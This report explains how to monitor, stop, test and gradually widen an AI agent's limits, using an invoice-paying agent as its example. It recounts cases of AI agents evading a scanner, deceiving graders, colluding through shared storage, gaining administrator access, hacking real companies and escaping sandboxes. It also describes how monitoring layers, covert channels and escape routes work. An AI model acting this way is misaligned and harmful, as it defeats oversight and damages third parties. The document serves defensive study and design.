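Rules in the harness usually apply to one action at a time, but several permitted actions can together cause harm. Suppose the company lets its agent email suppliers about missing order numbers. The agent might read a stationer's price list, copy some figures into a working file and email a second stationer. Each step is within its job, but together they could send one supplier's prices to a competitor.

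In a real case at OpenAI, a model built for very long tasks tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then took a series of steps, each of which looked acceptable on its own, while openly telling the user that it was trying to get past the scanner. Anyone reading the session from the beginning would have understood what the model was doing.

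In response, OpenAI added a trajectory monitor, which reviews the whole sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reads the record and either resumes the work or ends it. To test the monitor and its other new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. With the safeguards in place, OpenAI caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and it judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

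That judgement is debatable. In one case the monitor missed, the model had some stuck programs and issued a command to kill every program on that machine that it had permission to kill. The command did no harm, but only because it timed out before taking effect. OpenAI gives no catch rates, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its original behaviour. The test is encouraging evidence that the approach works, but it gives little indication of how often the monitor fails. The first version also interrupted people more than necessary, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

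The company also has to decide how long a trajectory is. The invoice agent clears its context after every invoice, so each session is short, and a pattern that builds up over a week doesn't appear in any one session. The monitor should therefore read the harness's log across sessions. If there are many agents, it also has to read across agents. A note that one of OpenAI's test agents left in the package service might have looked harmless by itself.

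### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

Having a capable model read everything an agent does might cost as much as running the agent, so OpenAI starts with cheap detectors and uses expensive ones only on what the cheap ones flag. The first layer consists of activation classifiers, small programs that inspect the numbers inside a model as it produces each token. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists three more automated layers before people take over: a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The later layers check tool calls, available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

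The saving is easy to calculate for a system with three layers:

monitoring cost = c₁ + f₁c₂ + f₁f₂c₃

Each c is the compute a layer uses on a piece of activity, as a share of the compute the agent used for it, and each f is the fraction of activity that a layer passes on. Suppose the first layer uses 1% as much compute as the agent and passes on 5% of the activity. The second uses as much as the agent (100%) and passes on 2% of what it receives. The third is a thorough investigation that uses 50 times as much as the agent. The total is 1% + 5% + 5%, or 11% of the agent's compute. Investigating everything thoroughly would take 5,000%.

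Those inputs are invented. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it monitors, and says the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. For a company that spends €40 a day on its invoice agent's model, 20% would be €8 a day.

Misses also accumulate across layers, because each layer receives only what the previous one flagged. If each of three layers catches 90% of the harmful activity that reaches it, the system catches only about 73%. The first layer should therefore lean towards false alarms, which later layers can discard.

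OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule is sensible because it settles in advance what to do when people are unsure.

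Most companies can't copy the first layer, because providers of closed models don't give customers access to the models' internal activity. They can instead use ordinary rules about amounts, counts and destinations. For invoices, such rules may work better, since a clerk can describe exactly what a suspicious payment looks like.

### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal its intentions. OpenAI's investigators found that the models in the July incident wrote explicitly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. But research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of why a model acts, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training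 to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

A monitor should treat suspicious reasoning as grounds for an alarm, but it shouldn't clear an action just because the reasoning looks innocent. The invoice company may receive only a summary of the reasoning from its provider, or none at all. The company's most important alerts should therefore depend on what the agent did, which the harness and the bank can record independently of the model.

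### The alarms of June and July 2026

OpenAI had several warnings before its test agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board in the package service, as well as some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool detected scanning on the research network and raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The scan may have looked like part of the exercise, since the test was meant to involve hacking. But agents had gained administrator control of the package service the day before the alarm, and they kept it for more than a week.

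The next alarm came on 5 July, after the service had failed. This time the responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of a complete takeover. They took the service offline and also cancelled the agents' credentials, but testing resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI repaired the service but didn't address the cooperation between agents that were supposed to be separate.

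Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI mentions no internal alarm from those days in its account of its response. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests involving the package service's permissions. Nobody connected them with Hugging Face at first. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. The flagged requests came from a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's internal systems. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned much later of its role in the one on Hugging Face.

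The agents moved much faster than the people investigating them. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. A team that reads its alerts only every morning could miss such an attack until it was over.

OpenAI took days to stop everything. It ended the active hacking tests on 20 July, and its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family. On 29 July, they found and shut down another version from the same family, which had little traffic.

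OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Its monitoring of model behaviour had focused on staff use and the main training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. In August the company made the new monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

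### The shutdown that failed on 20 September

The new system faced a real test a month later. On 20 September a research model in training got online and asked a public chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| Three minutes later | A person acknowledges it |
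| After the alert | The automatic shutdown fails to happen |
| About two and a half hours later | Somebody stops the run manually |

Detection was fast, and a person acknowledged the alert almost at once. But acknowledging an alert only records that someone has seen it, and the agent kept running. If OpenAI's August rule applied to this alert, the team should have paused the run about two hours earlier than it did.

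In its safety case, a reasoned argument that the training run was safe, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, according to the OpenAI report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and although monitoring detected this, the model still had nearly three hours before it was stopped. A sound argument would also have needed evidence that detection leads to a prompt stop. The same standard applies to Anthropic's argument in August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, for which it pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

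The known harm was small, since the agent only asked a chatbot for help. OpenAI still decided not to resume training the model after the pause, and planned a new run instead. Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend, on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to the finding when the article appeared.

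### What a working stop needs

Somebody on duty needs the authority to stop the agent without asking a manager. In June the on-call staff let a strange test continue rather than interrupt expensive research. It helps if one person can stop a run, but continuing after a serious alarm requires the agreement of a second person who knows what earlier responders found.

Operators should set the threshold for stopping an agent before an alarm occurs. People under pressure can find a reason why almost any odd event is harmless, especially if stopping would be disruptive. If software can test for the threshold, such as a connection to a forbidden address, it can stop the agent without waiting for a person to decide.

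The mechanism that stops an agent has to run outside the agent's own job. The model may not obey an instruction to stop, and a shutdown routine that runs alongside the agent may hang when the agent does. The harness can refuse further calls, and the virtual machine's host can end the agent's processes. Ending the model's output isn't enough, because a script the agent started may still be running.

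Whoever stops the agent must also cancel its credentials and any accounts it has created. The 22 administrator accounts at OpenAI would have remained after the agents that created them were stopped.

Stopping an agent requires a plan for its unfinished work, as does ending a run at a time limit. If an agent keeps a website running, an abrupt stop could take the site down, so the site's owner needs a simpler system ready to take over. Stopping an agent also cannot undo some of its effects. When OpenAI's long-running model published a research result on a public site, the company quickly withdrew the submission, but several participants in a public contest had already seen the method and used it.

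Finally, the company has to run shutdown drills. They are the easiest way to find out whether an alert triggers the shutdown and whether the person on duty has permission to order one.

OpenAI has since built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that tracks every job in which a research model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A complete list of running jobs would have helped in July, when staff found one version of the research model nine days after the first shutdown. OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down. A fault in it can therefore interrupt harmless research, but that is better than leaving models running with no way to stop them.

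The 35 seconds cover only the halt itself, the last part of the delay. Under OpenAI's August targets, an alert may take 30 minutes and the investigation another 30, so the halt accounts for about 1% of the total. Automatic stops can save far more time than a faster halt. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

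### Alerts and a stop rule for the invoice agent

The invoice company can base most of its alerts on the harness's log and the bank's records:

| Alert | Response |
|---|---|
| The bank reports a payment that isn't in the harness's log | Full stop |
| A script in the microVM succeeds in reaching the network | Full stop |
| The scope record changes during a run | Full stop |
| The agent attempts a forbidden action, such as changing bank details, on three invoices within an hour | Pause, and a clerk investigates |
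| One supplier is due more than five payments in a day | A clerk checks them before they leave |
| The day's payments pass €45,000 | A clerk looks for unusual invoices |

The first three should never happen in normal work, so software can act on them immediately. A failed attempt to reach the network belongs in the log but needn't stop anything, because ordinary software often tries to check for updates. The other alerts will sometimes have innocent causes, and the company should adjust the numbers after a few weeks.

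During a pause, the harness passes no calls and sends no payments. The clerk has 15 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if nobody does so, the pause becomes a full stop:

1. The harness refuses all new calls, and the scheduling software ends the agent's processes.
2. The harness freezes every payment in the one-hour hold.
3. A separate program, which doesn't depend on the harness, cancels the run's credentials at the bank.
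4. A clerk asks the bank about any payment that has gone out without a confirmation.
5. Somebody saves a copy of the log and the agent's files.
6. The finance manager decides when to restart, after somebody has found the cause and reset the agent.

The second step is easy to forget. The harness sends each payment an hour after the agent requests it, whether or not the agent is still running. If the company freezes the queue in time, it can cancel bad payments that the agent requested before anyone noticed a problem. If a pause or full stop begins within an hour of the first bad request, no bad payments go out. If it begins after two hours, about 25 payments from the first hour will have gone out, worth about €5,000, assuming the agent's normal pace and average payment.

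Any clerk in the accounts department should be able to order a full stop of the agent. A false alarm that halts it for two hours delays about 50 invoices, which few suppliers would notice, so clerks shouldn't hesitate.

Once a month, the company should run a drill by sending €1 between two of its own accounts without an entry in the harness's log. The first alert should trigger a full stop, and a clerk should time how long the agent takes to stop and the queue to freeze. The clerk should then try the old bank credential, and the drill fails if the bank still accepts it.

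## Testing the limits and deciding when to widen them

A drill can show that the stop works, but most of the agent's other limits go unused on an ordinary day, so nobody notices if one is missing. A sandbox with an accidental internet connection looks like a sealed one until a program tries to connect. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reached real organisations from a test environment that should have been closed.

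### Tests that reached real companies

All three developers had worked with Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking ability. In its exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access.

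Anthropic found this out only because it searched its past test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In six of the 141,006 runs it searched, Claude had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. The two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed.

Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, as Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports. The models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

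| Model | Did it stop? | What it had done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No, although it recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real | Taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No, because it decided the target was simulated | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and used one security company's credentials |
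| Anthropic's research model | Yes, once it realised the target was real | Broken into one company's application |
| Gemini | Yes, in all three cases, according to Google | Entered each company's systems |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

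Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but it warns that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison. It also says the safeguards in its released products would have blocked this behaviour. There is less evidence about Gemini, because Google had published no technical report when Raftari compared the cases. Google reportedly kept quiet at first because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. Even if Google's account is right, Gemini stopped only after it had got in, as did Anthropic's research model. A model that recognises its mistake can limit the harm, but the barrier still has to keep it from getting in.

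The January incident that Anthropic's first review missed involved an early prototype of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September and has asked METR to investigate independently.

*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model broke into a real website because the site had the same name as the exercise's invented target. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July dates from April, so an open connection had apparently gone unnoticed for about three months. A single attempt to load a web page from inside a test machine would have revealed it.

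A sealed environment doesn't suit every test. In another test that month, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access to download tools. It didn't specify what else they could do with the connection, and it later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Checks before the run would not have helped, because the connection was working as planned.

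Raftari concludes that an operator has to verify the boundary while the agent is running. Anthropic likewise says that testing every internet path beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have exposed its problem sooner.

### A test procedure for the invoice agent

The invoice company can test its own limits with harmless actions that the system ought to refuse or report:

1. **Try forbidden destinations.** A script in a microVM set up exactly like the agent's tries to load a web page that the company runs. The tester first loads the page from an ordinary computer, since a failed connection proves nothing if the page is down. The script then tries the internal systems that the agent shouldn't reach.
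2. **Plant dummy credentials.** The company leaves a fake login in a folder the agent has no reason to open. The login gives access to nothing, but any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The tester uses it once to check the alarm.
3. **Make harmless forbidden requests.** The tester asks the harness to pay €1 to a company account that isn't in the supplier register, to change an invented supplier's bank details, and to pay a test invoice twice.
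4. **Rehearse the stop.** The monthly drill covers this, but it should sometimes happen without warning and in the middle of a payment.
5. **Count the log entries.** The tester keeps a separate list of every test action. If the list has 40 actions and the log has 39, the company can't rely on the log to show that nothing else happened.

The third test should go straight to the harness, without involving the model. If the tester sends a fraudulent email, a well-behaved model may ignore it, and the company won't learn whether the harness would have let the payment through. Fraudulent emails are still worth sending as a separate test of the whole system.

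How often to test depends on how much the agent could do before somebody finds a fault. Suppose a technician opens a connection at 10:30 to install an update and forgets to close it. With monthly tests, the agent might process about 4,000 invoices while the connection is open. Testing at the start of each run reduces that to about 100, and testing every ten minutes reduces it to about four. The connection test takes seconds and needs no person, so the harness can run it every ten minutes and stop the agent if the test connects. The tests that make forbidden requests can run each morning before the first invoice.

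One named person should be responsible for the results. Anthropic and Irregular both had reason to check the connection, and each seems to have relied on the other's understanding of it.

The agent should also receive an accurate description of its environment. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. So if the invoice company tests its agent with invented suppliers, it should use names and addresses that don't belong to anybody.

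### When OpenAI tested its boundary with its own models

These tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. In October 2026 OpenAI published the results of a much more aggressive search, in which teams of its strongest agents tried to break out of its training environment. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that the agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. They found four kinds of weakness:

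- flaws in isolation software, which let agents get out of microVMs
- flaws in nearly every remaining service that had some limited connection to the internet
- flaws in supporting services, including those for logging and monitoring
- ways to pass information between environments that should have been separate, though most of these were slow and hard to use.

OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and added monitoring.

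These findings don't show how often an agent would try to escape during ordinary work, because OpenAI had told the agents to look for weaknesses and had given some of them source code and technical documents. The test shows that a boundary built by capable engineers still had many flaws, even after two serious failures. The flaws in logging and monitoring are a particular problem because the company would have relied on those services to detect the other flaws.

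The invoice company can't use hundreds of billions of tokens on testing, but it could pay an outside tester for a few days or let a separate agent attack a copy of the system. The copy must have no real credentials and no connection to the bank, or the test could repeat the accidents it is meant to prevent.

### Widening in stages

Once the limits work, the company can start to collect evidence about the agent. A medical pilot in Utah shows how to loosen supervision as that evidence builds up. Since 5 October 2026, the state has allowed an AI from a company called Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in October 2026, gives the stages:

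| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The first change affects only when the review happens, so the physician still sees every decision but can no longer prevent a bad one. The second reduces how many decisions the physician sees. Throughout, the AI can choose only from a short, fixed list of treatments applied to the skin. This makes the results easier to interpret, because a rise in errors can't come from a new kind of drug.

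OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out a similar order for new models, which go from sandboxed research to closely monitored use by staff, and only then to customers.

For the invoice agent, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What people check | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match invoices and draft payments | A clerk approves every payment | 3,000 invoices without an error |
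| 2 | Pay registered suppliers up to €500 | A clerk reviews every payment by the next day | Another 3,000 |
| 3 | Pay registered suppliers up to €2,000 | Ten random invoices a day, and for the first month every payment over €500 | Stays here |

The automated checks, the one-hour hold and the spending cap apply in the second and third stages. Larger invoices get extra attention at first because an agent that handles small orders well may still make mistakes on invoices with many lines.

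### How much a clean record proves

The number 3,000 comes from a piece of statistics called the rule of three. Suppose the agent gets a fraction p of invoices wrong, and errors occur independently. The chance that n invoices in a row are all correct is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

After n checks that find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a run of n clean checks would happen less than 5% of the time.

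| Clean checks | Error rate is probably below | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Half a day's invoices |
| 500 | 0.6% | Two and a half days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15 working days |

The first two rows match the points where Utah loosens its supervision. If the physician finds no mistakes in 500 patients, that result supports an error rate below 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for a skin cream, but it would be much too high for a drug that can kill. For the invoice agent, an error rate below 0.1% would mean at most one wrong payment a week on average.

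Checking all 3,000 invoices by hand at three minutes each takes 150 hours, or about a month of a clerk's time. Checking a sample of ten a day takes far less work each day, but it would take 300 working days to cover as many invoices, so a company should check everything early on and sample later. Sampling is also slow to reveal a change in the error rate. If the rate jumped to 2%, the agent would make four mistakes a day, and the sample would take more than five working days on average to catch the first one.

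A good agent can easily fail to produce a clean record. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the target, it has only a 22% chance of getting 3,000 invoices in a row right, so the company needs to decide in advance what happens after an error. One error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Supporting the same 0.1% then takes about 4,700 checks, or 24 working days instead of 15. The company shouldn't restart the count after each error, because even a poor agent will pass by luck if it gets enough chances.

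The bound also assumes that the clerk notices every error. If the clerk catches only 80% of them, 3,000 checks that find no errors support an upper bound of about 0.125% on the error rate.

### Where the rule fails

Some failures are too rare to measure by testing. If a failure would empty a €2 million account, even a one-in-a-million chance per payment is worth worrying about. To support that figure, the company would need three million payments without such a failure, which would take this agent 60 years. The company therefore has to prevent the failure by keeping the agent away from the account.

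In Anthropic's own tests, Claude entered real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who examined 3,000 of those runs at random would have had an 88% chance of finding none of the six.

Resistance to attack needs its own tests, because attackers don't behave like random errors. If nobody sends the agent a fraudulent email during its 15 trial days, its clean record is no evidence of how it would respond to one. The tests should use hostile emails written by someone trying to make the attack work.

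The record also applies only to the system that produced it. A new model, prompt or tool may fail in new ways, even if it's better on average. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The invoice company might see a better completion rate from such a model and not realise that the model also tried harder to get around a refusal.

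For this reason, the company should fix the version of the model it uses, if the provider allows that, and treat every changed version as a new agent. It can test the new version in hours rather than weeks by having it process the last 3,000 invoices in a test copy and comparing its answers with the correct ones. If the results are good, the new version can draft payments for a few days before it starts making them.

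Finally, 15 days in March don't include the year-end rush or a supplier who switches currency. The company should look at which kinds of invoice its 3,000 checks covered, and keep requiring a clerk's approval for the kinds that rarely appeared.

### When to narrow, pause and resume

A company needs rules for reducing an agent's freedom as well as for increasing it. OpenAI's three pauses in 2026 are examples. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped the frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume. Safety research was the first to move to the new, more secure environments.

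In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and used smaller runs to test its safeguards. In September, after a model got online and an automatic shutdown failed, OpenAI suspended the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. According to TechSpot, work would resume once OpenAI had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing.

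Resuming one kind of work at a time is sensible because it keeps any remaining fault from affecting everything at once. OpenAI's public criteria were vaguer. Beaumont quotes the company as saying training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and outsiders can't check whether a company is confident. An operator under pressure to restart will also find it easier to become confident than to pass a test it set in advance.

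The invoice company could write its rules as follows:

| What happens | Response | Before returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong payment with an ordinary cause | Count it and keep going | Nothing further |
| Two wrong payments in a week from the same cause | A clerk approves invoices of that kind | Somebody fixes the cause, and 300 such invoices are correct |
| A new model, prompt or tool | Return to drafting | Replay of past invoices, then a few days of correct drafts |
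| A failed boundary test, a used dummy login or a gap in the log | Pause everything | Repair, then a full test by someone who didn't make the repair |

The 300 invoices in the second row support an error rate below 1%, which is enough for a narrow category that a clerk will keep sampling. The company should pause the agent after a failed boundary test, even if no money is missing, because it no longer knows what the agent can reach. After a pause, the agent should go back to drafting payments and move through the stages faster than the first time.

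### Safety cases

The evidence for widening an agent's limits is scattered across test results, error counts and logs. A safety case combines it into one argument that other people can challenge. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI regards full safety cases as a goal to work towards, since each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

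*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes the main rules in OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone outside the team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the argument triggers a plan to pause all the affected runs.

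The rule on the dissenting report is probably the most valuable of these, because the people who build a system tend to share the mistaken assumptions built into it. The veto may be weaker than it sounds, since everyone who holds it works for the company that pays for a delay. OpenAI also wants its internal oversight bodies to have access to the documents, and says it will publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

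A small company can fit a useful safety case on one page:

| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than €50,000 a day | The bank refused a test payment above the cap | Access to a second account |
| Scripts can't reach the internet | A connection test every ten minutes | A change to the network that the test doesn't cover |
| Fewer than one payment in 1,000 is wrong | 3,000 clean checks | A new model, or many invoices of a new kind |
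| A clerk can stop the agent within 15 minutes | The last monthly drill | Nobody on duty who knows the procedure |

The third column matters most once the agent has been running for a while and people have stopped thinking about the assumptions. Anyone who changes the network or opens a bank account should have to check this page first. A colleague from another department can write the dissenting report in an hour or two, and might start by asking what happens when the clerk who runs the drills is ill.

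### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance supports most of this, though in general terms. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access gradually. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is broader, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Raftari explains that the framework treats these functions as continuous work rather than a single compliance exercise. NIST's separate cybersecurity framework adds detection, response and recovery. Raftari finds these categories useful but thinks agents need more detailed rules about task scope, permission to use tools and communication between agents.

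In the Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) deal more directly with an operator's daily choices. Their companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including least privilege, validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight. They warn that some of the practices are well established while others, especially for groups of agents, are still open research. They also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This is certainly true of the incident in which nobody had checked whether a test machine was connected to the internet.

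A company can use the Singapore principles to find gaps in its plan and the NIST functions to assign responsibility for them. It still has to choose its own numbers, such as a payment cap of €2,000 or a target of 3,000 clean checks, based on what mistakes cost and how much of a clerk's time it is willing to pay for.

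## What security practice from other fields offers and where it falls short

Almost none of the invoice company's limits are new. Computer scientists argued for narrow permissions in the 1970s, banks have long split payment work between clerks, and US brokers must cap the orders their software sends to the stock market. Each practice was designed for a particular problem and relies on assumptions that may not hold for an AI agent.

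### Checking every access

Early time-sharing computers let many people use one machine, so operators had to stop users from reading or damaging one another's files. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the best-known rules for this to Multics, an early multi-user system whose protections Jerome Saltzer summarized in five principles in 1974. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder expanded the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko still showed students the original page in *Principles* (2017).

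That list includes both least privilege and complete mediation. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system identifies the user running it, looks up that user's permissions, and then opens the file or refuses. The program has no other route to the file. The invoice company's harness checks tool calls in the same way.

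Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why a system should list what it permits and refuse everything else. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions usually lets something through and may go unnoticed. For example, a supplier whom a clerk forgot to register will ask about the missing payment, but a fraudster who benefits from a gap in a blacklist won't report it.

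Complete mediation needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is difficult with agents. On a time-sharing computer, the operating system could identify the user who had started a program. When the invoice agent requests a payment, the harness can identify the model as the requester, but not whether the company's instructions or a stranger's email prompted the request.

Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which once made it easier for data to be run as instructions. Many now mark areas of memory as data and don't run anything stored there. Language models have a similar problem but no equally reliable barrier, so Pirch and colleagues recommend labelling text by its origin and having software outside the model enforce rules based on the labels. This can stop a stranger's email from triggering a payment, but the agent still has to use information from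 that email to do its job.

Least privilege also assumes that somebody knows what a task requires. Ji and colleagues count any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request as excessive, but they concede that this set is often unknown in advance. A clerk can list the actions needed to process invoices, but for a personal assistant that plans a trip one day and disputes a bill the next, any list will allow too much or too little.

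Even a perfect list of permissions doesn't prevent the harm that permitted actions can do. A time-sharing system did its job if a careless user could ruin only their own files. But the invoice agent spends the company's money, so the company bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake within its permissions.

### The confinement problem

Access checks keep a program away from data it shouldn't read, but a program may also leak data that it needs. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

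| Channel | Lampson's example | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The program writes to a file that its owner reads later | A file on a shared drive |
| Legitimate | The program hides data in the bill for its services | The amount of a payment |
| Covert | The program varies how hard the computer works, and another program measures the effect | The moment at which a payment goes out |

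Complete isolation would close all three channels, but Lampson considered it impractical. A more useful rule is that a confined program may call another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. OpenAI broke this rule in 2026 when it let its test containers call a package service that had its own internet connection.

Lampson proposed that the customer decide what goes into the remaining channels. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, much as companies do with purchase orders, and the supplier could refuse the job. The invoice company can apply this idea by having the harness take each payment's details from company records.

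If an agent may pay any amount up to the value of a €200 order, it can choose among 20,000 amounts in cents. Its choice can carry log₂(20,000), or about 14 bits of information, which is enough to send three letters to a dishonest supplier who knows the code. If the harness instead calculates the exact amount from the order and the delivery record, the agent can't use the amount to send a message.

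Covert channels are harder to close. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson concluded that systems can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels slows the system unreasonably. The invoice company already holds payments for an hour, so sending them in fixed batches would hide most of the timing with almost no extra overhead.

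Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. OpenAI's test agents, for example, left messages for one another in folder names. A small company should deal with shared storage and payment details first, and worry about timing channels only if its data would interest a very determined spy.

Confinement can protect the invoice company's price list, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying the wrong supplier, which is the company's most likely loss. Lampson set aside the risk that a program does its job badly, partly because the customer at least has the wrong results as evidence. When the result is a completed bank transfer, the customer gets that evidence only after the money has gone.

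### The confused deputy

In 1988, Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described an accident in which every permission check worked as designed. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code for the computer to run, kept statistics in a system folder, so staff gave it permission to write there.
2. The same folder contained the customers' billing records.
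3. A user told the compiler to save some optional output and gave the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to the folder, and the output replaced the billing records.

Hardy describes a compiler that had one permission from Tymshare and another from the user, and could not indicate which one it was using. He calls such a program a confused deputy. Ji and colleagues describe a version of this problem on Android phones, where an app without permission to read the phone's location gets the location through the settings app.

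Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous when somebody later gave the compiler a new permission. The invoice company should therefore review the agent's whole job whenever it adds a permission, even if the new one looks harmless.

Tymshare first let programs choose which of their two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a thing and allow the holder to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have one ticket for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the output. The user would have no ticket for the billing file, so they couldn't pass one to the compiler.

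The harness can give the invoice agent a similar ticket that lets it pay supplier 112 up to €340, once, for this order. If someone emails the agent to ask that the money go elsewhere, the agent has no ticket for the new account.

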